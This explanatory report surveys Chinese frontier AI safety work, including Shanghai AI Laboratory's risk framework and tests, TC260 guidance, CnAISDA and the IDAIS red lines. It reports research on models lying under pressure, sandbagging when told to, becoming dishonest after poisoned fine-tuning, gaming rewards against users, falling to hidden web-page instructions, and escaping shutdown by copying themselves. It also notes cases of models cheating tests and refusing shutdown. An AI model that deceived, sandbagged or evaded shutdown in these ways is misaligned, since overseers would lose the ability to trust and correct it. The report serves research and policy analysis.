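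Safe RLHF, the Peking University method, had already made a small chatbot both more helpful and less harmful. SafeWork-R1 extends that kind of result to a model that reasons at length. This result is evidence against the idea that safety training always makes a model worse at other things. The AI-45° Law is a broader claim about a whole series of increasingly capable models. To test it, researchers would have to apply the same method to successively stronger models and see whether the safety gains kept growing too.

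### From a diagonal to coloured zones

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which turns the red and yellow lines into a procedure. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, first sorts risks by source. Misuse comes from malicious people, loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine human control, and accidents from operators' errors or a model's misjudgements. Systemic risks arise when society's institutions are not ready for the technology.

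Analysts then describe how a particular harm could happen, using three elements:

- the deployment environment, meaning where the system runs and what it can reach;
- the threat source, meaning who or what would cause the harm;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the system must be able to do for the harm to happen.

Together these produce the two lines. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to it. Testers measure whether a model could bring about such a scenario and place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers may release a green model as usual but should keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red model, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has come down.

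In a cyberattack, for example, the threat source is a criminal who wants to break into a company. The environment is a network of computers with software flaws, and the AI agent has ordinary hacking tools. The enabling capability is finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and using the compromised machine to reach others. If the red line were an AI-run attack that shuts down a city's hospitals, a suitable yellow line might be an agent that can move through a protected network without help.

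Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 of the laboratory's risk report, measure this in two ways. The first is a set of security exercises in which a model must break into a server and find hidden text. These indicate how much the model could help a human attacker. The second, PACEbench, tests whether an agent can carry out an attack alone. It has 32 simulated environments built around known software flaws, and the agent gets five attempts at each. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores on four kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, did best.

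| Task | Environments | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5's score | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into one vulnerable machine | 17 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.118 |
| Find and attack the weak machines among several | 7 | 0.3 | 0.370 | 0.111 |
| Break into machines in sequence | 5 | 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.040 |
| Get past a modern firewall | 3 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.067 |

The total is about 0.335 out of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 0.280, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the best Chinese model with 0.190. Agents did fairly well against a single vulnerable machine, but when a network included both vulnerable and secure machines, many wasted effort on the secure ones. In the hardest sequence, which combined three flaws across two linked networks, Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got only as far as the first machine.

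According to the report's text, no model got past any of the three firewalls, but in its table Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 have credit for one. Without that credit, Claude's total would be about 0.27. ByteDance's Seed-OSS is also described as the weakest model, but two others score lower in the table. The conclusion covers seven models, while the table lists ten. Some passages may be left over from an earlier version.

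Liu and colleagues conclude that the threat of advanced autonomous attacks was still low. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but a score of 0.335 doesn't establish where the yellow line should be. Experts must still decide that, so the problem of the missing scale remains in a smaller form. The conclusion also covers only models available by the end of January 2026. By July, Concordia AI was reporting in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that the risk indices from its separate monitoring project had risen severalfold.

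### The first round of tests

The original version of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) appeared in the same month as the framework. It covers 18 models from seven developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirteen of the models had open weights. The researchers ran some of the tests with Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI safety institute.

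| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | The testers could not rule out yellow for most models |
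| Collusion between AI agents | No zone, because the risk depends on more than a single model's abilities |

No model reached the red zone. The results on biological and chemical risks are the most uncomfortable. Researchers tested whether models could troubleshoot laboratory procedures, whether they had dangerous knowledge and whether they refused to share it. To assign a zone from these results, the researchers needed a much more detailed account of how an attacker might use a model's help, which they did not yet have.

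A model can get a green rating even when tests find problems. In the deception tests, researchers asked models neutral questions to establish what they took to be true, then pressured them to say something else. About 83 per cent of the models did so. In another test, researchers told models to score below their usual level on a general knowledge exam, and the models that followed instructions best were also the best at hiding their ability. The second result is a warning to anyone who relies on evaluations, but because the models were told to underperform, it doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

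The report also shows that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, which supports the idea behind the diagonal. If that pattern holds more widely, safety will not rise with capability unless developers work to improve it.

### What version 1.5 changed

The February 2026 update by Liu and colleagues tests 13 newer models, most of them Chinese, and revisits five of the seven areas. It leaves out collusion, as well as biological and chemical risks, where the first report had been least certain. Its summary table no longer puts models in zones, so readers can't tell directly whether any of the new ones moved from green to yellow.

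To test persuasion, the researchers had one model try to reverse the opinion of another model playing a voter. The ten persuaders succeeded in 82.2 to 98.8 per cent of attempts, counting any shift in the intended direction, however small, as a success. In a second experiment, persuaders tried to manipulate how a model voted and succeeded in 65.3 to 94.4 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, so more capable models were not always more manipulative here.

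In the first report, the laboratory tested persuasion on people and found that more capable models were generally better at it. The new experiments show only that AI systems can persuade one another. That could matter if companies let agents negotiate or make decisions for them, but a model trained to be agreeable may be much easier to convince than a person with firm views. Liu and colleagues think this agreeableness partly explains why the models changed their opinions. After they trained two small Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, including how people resist persuasion, the average shift in opinion fell by 62 per cent in one and 49 per cent in the other.

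The new work on deception concerns how a model might become dishonest by accident. The researchers trained four open-weight models on ordinary question-and-answer data mixed with a small amount of bad medical advice, then tested their honesty under pressure on other subjects. Even when bad advice made up only 1 per cent of the data, dishonesty rose about 30 percentage points above the original model's level in one of Alibaba's Qwen models and about 24 points in Seed-OSS. Cleaner data reduced the effect but did not remove it. Subtle errors often did about as much harm as obvious ones, and they are harder for developers to find.

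Liu and colleagues also studied agents that change through experience by saving memories and writing their own tools. Many learned shortcuts that earned a high score but worked against the people they were supposed to serve, or reused unsafe tools they had made earlier. Reminding them to be safe helped only a little.

A more encouraging result came from an experiment with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers let agents read posts there and rewrite the file that described their own character and aims. They then gave four models a file that one agent had rewritten, and tried to trick them with hidden instructions on web pages. Fewer attacks succeeded than before, but for two of the models the improvement was one attack in 30 (3.33 percentage points). Moltbook also had unusually many posts about security, so agents that read a different forum might change for the worse.

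### Copying under threat

The update includes a new test of self-replication, which concerns one of the laboratory's red lines, unauthorised copying. The researchers put agents in charge of a service running on a cluster of computers, where an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service. An agent could start more copies in the same place, where the process would shut them down again, or set up a separate service that the process did not target. The researchers counted only the second as a successful escape. They ran this test on 21 versions of the older models from 2025, not on the 13 new ones.

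Copying was common, but escape was much rarer. Mistral's model started new copies in every trial but never escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest escape rate, at 70 per cent of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash escaped in only 20 per cent and made far more copies than it needed, the clearest example of careless resource use.

Liu and colleagues describe this as behaviour under an existential threat, but the agents seem to have been following instructions. The researchers had told each one to keep its service available at all times and to take appropriate measures if copies began to disappear. The agents running on Claude, Gemini and GPT also can't have met the report's own definition of self-replication, which requires an agent to copy its weights. Those models' weights stay on their companies' servers, so the agents could copy only the software that connects to them.

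The experiment is better evidence of a less dramatic danger, which is that an agent with a legitimate task and broad permissions may take far more computing power than it needs or get around a limit its operators set on purpose. The Fudan experiments, which tested whether a system could make a working copy of itself, are more directly relevant to the red line.

Version 1.5 puts more weight on remedies than the first report did. In its main security experiment, one AI agent attacks a system and writes up each flaw, and another uses the write-up to repair the code. After five rounds, the repairs succeeded in 90 per cent of cases without breaking the service. When agents cooperated instead of competing, as many as 60 per cent of their repairs stopped the attack only by disabling the service.

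### How it compares with American safety policies

Much of the framework would be familiar to an American AI company. METR found that such policies commonly include capability thresholds, safeguards on deployment and conditions for halting it, and the Shanghai framework has all three. Yang and colleagues presented the yellow line as an extension of Anthropic's policy. "Red line" was a familiar term in the West too, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses it for the point at which a developer must pause and find a way to make its system safe. The framework's definition of loss of control is almost the same as the one in the *International AI Safety Report*.

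The Shanghai framework covers a broader range of risks than American policies, which concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It also covers persuasion, self-replication and groups of agents that commit fraud together. It includes accidents and systemic risks, although the first report did not test for accidents. The laboratory says it chose these risks partly because they threaten "societal stability", a phrase that in China can refer to political control, but none of the seven areas is about forbidden political content.

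American policies and the Shanghai reports use similar labels for different tests. In American policies, automated AI research usually means that a model could do the work of human researchers and so speed up AI progress. The Shanghai reports use "uncontrolled AI R&D" for models that appear to follow their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, and for agents that drift into unsafe habits. The 2025 report placed every model below the yellow line in this area, but that result does not rule out that some could do a large share of a researcher's job.

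The most important difference is that Anthropic's policy commits Anthropic to certain measures for its own models, while the laboratory mostly assesses models that belong to others. Its reports don't oblige DeepSeek or OpenAI to do anything if a model is rated yellow. The 13 open-weight models in the first report could no longer be released in a controlled way, because anyone could already download them. Concordia AI has since worked on this problem with a developer, Z.AI, which grew out of Tsinghua University and releases open models itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists Z.AI staff among its contributors.

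## Chinese policy scholars and state bodies: safety alongside development

Chinese officials and the scholars who advise them treat developing AI quickly and keeping it under control as a single task. They expect the state to lead both parts, mostly through technical standards, testing and rules for developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory can rate another developer's model as dangerous, but only the state can make that developer respond.

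Chinese officials usually promise "equal emphasis" on development and *anquan* (safety or security). Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did so in September 2026 and called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The same promise appears in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), guidance from TC260, the committee that writes China's main AI safety standards, but the sentence containing it also makes innovation the first priority.

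Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, sees no conflict between safety and development. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argues that there is no fixed balance to find between them, that safeguards should match the specific risks that appear as the technology develops, and that innovation without safety could become destructive. This is close to the Shanghai laboratory's idea that safety should rise with capability. However, Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that Beijing gives more weight to opportunities than to risks in both its rhetoric and its actions.

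Academics bring many policy ideas to China's leadership. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, add that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so research tends to follow national goals. The scholars who worry most about catastrophe therefore work as advisers inside the system, and few campaign against the government's plans for AI.

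### How catastrophic risk entered policy

Some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s. In 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. The concern first appeared prominently in policy in 2021, when an advisory committee to the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI. The committee, chaired by Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, included a call to keep AI "always under human control".

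The norms were only principles, and the binding rules of those years dealt with more immediate matters: recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in July 2023. The generative AI rules require providers to assess the *anquan* of their services. Singer and colleagues explain that these assessments mainly check that a chatbot will not produce politically sensitive content.

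The final version of the 2023 rules was less strict than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety. In these rules, the phrase marked a loosening of control at a time when the government wanted growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns. Even so, companies had waited months for the rules before launching their chatbots, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

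Concern about catastrophic risk spread in China largely through contact with foreign scientists and governments. Chinese academics signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Despite much controversy, Britain invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park that November, where China joined other governments in acknowledging that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, which gave Chinese scholars examples to copy.

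In July 2024 the party's leaders met for the Third Plenum to set economic and social plans for the next five years. Their decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It was the party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then, but it did not specify which risks the system should cover. The decision listed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests concern about large-scale danger, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, that the goal required research into "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of large models.

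The leadership has since been more specific. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the officials. Three months later, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he warned publicly that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

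### A network that represents China abroad

After the Bletchley summit, several Chinese groups wanted to become the country's counterpart to the new AI safety institutes abroad. Organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The government avoided choosing among them. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, as a coalition of existing institutions.

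Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies that belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a think tank that also tests models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, is a more surprising choice because it has little connection with AI safety and mostly supports industry associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help or speak for development among members who care more about safety.

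The association's main job is to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, they found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its website seemed to exist only in English. Some members test models, but the association does not. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

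Canada, France and India, like China, spread the work of an AI safety institute across a network of existing bodies. France and India said nothing about losing control of advanced AI when they launched theirs, but a document that CnAISDA presented in Paris names "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The English version proposes early warning thresholds for systems that pose such risks. The Chinese version mentions early warning but no thresholds, so foreign readers could get a firmer idea of what the network wants than Chinese readers.

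It was also unclear at first which part of the government backed the association. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at that agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that the institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Huo's position is consistent with the guess but doesn't prove it.

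### The people behind it

The network is centred on Tsinghua. It uses the university's address and telephone number, and three of the four people most closely connected with it work there.

Fu Ying, who contributes diplomatic experience, was the association's most visible champion. She announced it in Paris and wrote about it in the *South China Morning Post*, although its website did not mention her in 2025. She runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. She wants the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks even while they compete in other areas, and Concordia AI reports that she argued for this again at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026.

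Xue Lan has the closest ties to domestic policy. Besides chairing the committee behind the 2021 norms, he advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He leads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted the Paris launch. He was also the lead drafter of a paper by several Chinese institutions that describes AI safety as a global public good.

As a Turing Award winner, Andrew Yao brings scientific prestige to AI safety. Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter, and graduates of his undergraduate programme have gone on to prominent AI start-ups. His standing lets him speak bluntly inside China. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

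Zeng Yi, who proposed co-alignment, was one of the first to promote a Chinese AI safety network. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a national network whose name was almost identical to CnAISDA's current Chinese name. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which serves the city much as a national institute would serve a country, and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI policy.

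Analysts disagree about how much influence these scholars have. Singer and colleagues take the Politburo's warning as a sign that the scholars' ideas may be reaching top leaders, but think the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in international talks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that much of the academic debate has little effect on policy. Diplomacy can't fully explain the government's interest in AI safety, because the Third Plenum had called for a domestic system of supervision seven months before the Paris launch, and the government has continued to develop guidance for Chinese developers since.

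Two groups of legal scholars have drafted proposals for a general AI law, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that both began to address extreme risks in early 2026. One group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers to monitor and assess their models for loss of control, and to prevent failures that spread from one system to another. The government has shown interest in legislation but has not committed to a comprehensive law.

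### The safety framework and loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official account of what Chinese experts fear. TC260 has published three versions, one each September since 2024, working under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. TC260 brought together research institutes, companies and specialist bodies for version 3.0, including one of the regulator's technical centres, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

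The framework pairs each kind of risk with technical measures against it. Some risks are inherent in the technology, such as biased training data or a model that nobody can explain. Others come from how people use AI, such as criminals using deepfakes for fraud. Version 2.0 put indirect effects on society, such as lost jobs, in a separate category. Each new edition has also gone further on loss of control.

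| Version | Loss of control | Other main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control | The basic list of risks and countermeasures |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | This could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle | Risks from open-weight models, more detail on weapons and jobs, and a system for grading risks |
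| 3.0 (September 2026) | AI is already starting to improve itself, and may develop beyond human prediction and control | Separate treatment of agents and robots, and an appendix on managing agents |

The first version described loss of control as a future possibility that could not be ruled out. The Standard reports that the regulator's website later published an expert's explanation that the new principle in version 2.0 was meant to protect human survival. In version 3.0, the drafters described a trend that they believed had already begun. They ask for "attention and vigilance" but do not predict that people will lose control.

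The proposed remedies are less impressive than the warnings. For loss of control, version 2.0 recommended that people make the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An emergency switch is useful when an agent has made a mistake, but much less useful when a system has copied itself elsewhere or learned to avoid shutdown. Version 3.0 discusses real cases of models that cheated in tests and refused to shut down, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary in OhmyNews.

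Version 2.0 also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. For open-weight models, which criminals can retrain, it proposed little more than better assessment of flaws that pass from one model to the next. Sheehan and Singer call this answer unsatisfying, but note that the document was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks.

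The grading system is a more distinctive contribution. It considers how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to extremely serious risk. If one company uses a model to recommend films and another uses the same model to help run a power grid, the second use should receive a higher grade. The capability thresholds in American companies' policies depend mainly on what the model can do, so they would treat the two uses more alike.

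Version 3.0 applies similar thinking to AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than chatbots. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, and a person should approve any high-risk action. When an organisation retires an agent, it should withdraw the agent's credentials and clear up any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. A company could adopt these controls for today's agents without deciding whether superintelligence is likely.

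The framework is not compulsory, though China Daily quotes Wen as saying that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark. TC260 also turns the framework into standards. It published a plan for them four months after version 1.0, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Sheehan and Singer take this as evidence that the framework is mainly for domestic use, despite its English translation. They also point out that TC260 released version 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. Version 3.0 came out during the 2026 cybersecurity week.

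In March 2026 TC260 created a separate working group for AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director. At its first meeting he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to seek agreements with other countries to recognise each other's test results. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT and from cybersecurity and police research bodies. Zhou, a scientist concerned about frontier risk, now leads much of the drafting, but he works with people whose institutions deal mainly with hacking and public order.

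### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the main non-governmental group in this community. Brian Tse founded and runs the group, which works from Beijing and Singapore. It connects people who would otherwise have few reasons to meet. In 2025 it worked with Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups to run a workshop in Shanghai on how countries should handle an AI crisis. The partners held another in Munich in 2026. Concordia AI's July 2026 forum in Shanghai included Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

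Concordia AI's regular *State of AI Safety in China* reports have made it a leading source for English-speaking readers. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the 2026 edition came out on 14 July with an interactive website, just before China's largest AI conference. The 2025 edition covered technical research and governance up to June of that year, and the group published a similar survey of Singapore at the same time.

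It also tests models itself. In May 2026 its monitoring project reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. The May result is especially relevant to Chinese policy because tests of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests would not reveal the lack of progress on loss of control.

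Concordia AI has no power over developers. It also has reasons to be polite about the institutions it covers, because it works with several of them, including the Shanghai laboratory, whose risk framework it helped write. Its newsletter has still reported that Chinese companies' disclosures about safety practices are generic, and that CAICT's published tests cover much less than its plans do.

### The World AI Conference and a new organisation

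The World AI Conference, held each July in Shanghai, shows how much more importance Chinese officials now give AI safety. The premier, Li Qiang, gave the opening speech in 2024 and 2025, the first official of his rank to do so. In 2025, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on safety, although the number of smaller sessions on safety and governance rose only from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

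In 2026 Xi Jinping gave the WAIC keynote for the first time. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that he organised China's approach to AI around four aims: openness and shared development, awareness of risk and control of AI, respect for different cultures, and global governance by consensus. He also distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones. Kristy Loke, one of the contributors, thinks this overlaps with the Western distinction between AI systems escaping control and people misusing them. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

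Xi also promoted the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li had proposed it a year earlier, with few details beyond a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. Reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy.

WAICO's programme focuses more on access to AI than on preventing catastrophe. Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries, and promised cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). This matches what many governments want. In submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI that month, governments gave priority to building their own capacity, while most non-governmental groups ranked safety first.

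Some observers see WAICO as a way for China to set standards and make other countries depend on its technology before the United Nations can agree on anything. Others see it as a useful supplement, because it offers the same kinds of help as a fund the UN has proposed. Alvin Wang Graylin thinks the first group is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the organisation's work. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers, since a boycott would leave the subject to China.

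Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. A year later, the two seemed to have different roles. CnAISDA's members were still taking part in technical workshops and talks with foreign experts, while WAICO concentrated on training and access.

### Does safety mostly mean content security?

The main criticism of this community is that by "safety" it mostly means content security, the control of forbidden material. Graylin heard this in Shanghai from people close to China's regulators, who described the working definition of safety as security and control of information. He also found that AI companies treated safety as complying with the rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. If he is right, a foreign government that agrees to cooperate on "AI safety" might help legitimise censorship.

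Chinese law gives the charge considerable support. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules up to late 2025. Even version 3.0 of the framework, which covers agents at length, lists among its risks unlawful information that threatens the state's ideological security. It also classes foreign export controls as a risk inherent in AI, because they can cut off supplies. A government can address many risks at once, but a list this broad lets officials claim progress on safety without reducing the chance of catastrophe.

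Triolo attended the same conference and came to a different conclusion. He accepts that *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability in China, but believes this is changing, and points to the growing number of laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that study catastrophic risk. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin describes regulators and AI companies, while Triolo mostly describes the bodies that advise and test them.

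The regulator itself also appears to be paying more attention to risks other than political content. In May 2026 it joined the economic planning agency and the industry ministry in a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions. On 1 September, according to The Standard, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, singled out as a concern frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems.

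OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can install themselves, spread quickly in China in early 2026, and security agencies warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security published advice called "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which attracted more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu. The advice also covered misinformation, so content security was still a concern, but the main worry was software that acts without its user's permission.

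Testing has changed more slowly. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Its first results under the new scheme dealt with agents on personal devices, and the categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. CAICT appears to rank loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for now.

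Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Chinese Communist Party's control. This gives the party, which works hard to manage information, its own reason to take loss of control seriously, and makes its concern more believable. But Chinese officials and foreign safety researchers may not want the same remedy, since officials could respond by increasing the state's control over AI and everyone who uses it.

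The charge is therefore stronger against China's binding rules than against its recent guidance and research. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could narrow that gap, depending on the tests it requires. Limiting an agent's permissions and recording its actions would reduce everyday accidents, but a standard aimed at preventing catastrophe would also have to test whether an agent deceives its operators or resists being switched off.

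## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: extreme risk as a common danger

Several scholars who advise Beijing on AI also argue for AI safety abroad, alongside Western scientists. Since October 2023 they have met five times in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and each meeting has produced a joint statement, mostly addressed to governments. The signatories believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that would spread across borders. They also think scientists from rival countries can agree on this, because it is a question about how the technology behaves.

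In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue that companies are trying to build general systems that act and pursue goals on their own. They warn that the risks include large-scale social harm, malicious use and a permanent loss of human control. Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. His co-authors include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the search company Baidu.

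Researchers in Beijing and Boston can both test whether a model can copy itself or help somebody design a virus, and they should get the same answer. How much risk to accept and who may order a company to stop are political choices. The IDAIS statements cover both scientific and political questions, but the signatories' expertise counts for much more on what AI systems can do than on who should control them.

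Supporters compare the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty of them met two years later in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits the conferences with helping to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, among other agreements. He argues that the most ambitious and least cautious people now drive AI development, and that only disinterested scientists with inside knowledge of the technology have the moral weight to correct this. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third dialogue, so he is not a neutral judge.

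### How a dialogue works

Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, founded the series. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises it, usually with local partners. The guests are mainly computer scientists and specialists in law, policy or diplomacy. According to Tsinghua AIR (2023), the institute that Zhang founded, more than 20 experts attended the first meeting, and only some signed the statement.

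The meetings last two to four days. Participants discuss research and possible rules, then draft the statement, and policymakers usually join after the draft is ready. In Venice the scientists spent the first half of the event on the statement and then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In Beijing they finished their statement on the first day and met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second.

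Officials do not negotiate the text, so the scientists can ask for more than any government would concede, but no government has committed itself to anything. The signatories do include former officials. Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister, has signed three of the statements, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed one.

### Oxford: registration and shutdown

The first dialogue took place from 18 to 20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement's 19 signatories warn that AI may soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems may escape human control altogether. They add that even aligned systems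 could destabilise existing institutions.

They recommend that governments require developers to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. They also want governments to monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. If a system crosses a red line, its operators should have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety, and government agencies should fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

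The Chinese version sounds slightly more certain than the English. In English the signatories believe that AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, while in Chinese they believe that it "will" (将).

### Beijing: the five red lines

The Oxford signatories asked for red lines but did not name any. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the second dialogue that March, lists five. The examples below are added for illustration.

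| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | An agent rents a server and installs a working copy of itself |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | An agent that manages one budget gives itself access to all the others |
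| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | A chatbot helps an amateur design a chemical weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An agent breaks into a bank and halts its payments |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | A model hides its hacking ability during a safety test |

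The ban on deception protects the other four red lines, which regulators can enforce only if tests reveal what a system can do. It does not cover ordinary lies, such as a chatbot misleading a customer about a refund.

Some of the red lines limit what an AI system is able to do, while the one on power seeking limits what it does. This difference affects whether any system has already crossed a line. In 2024, Fudan University researchers claimed that two systems had crossed the line on replication, but the researchers had told the systems to replicate, which a developer could call human approval. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" are even more open to argument, and a regulator would have to define them before it could enforce the lines.

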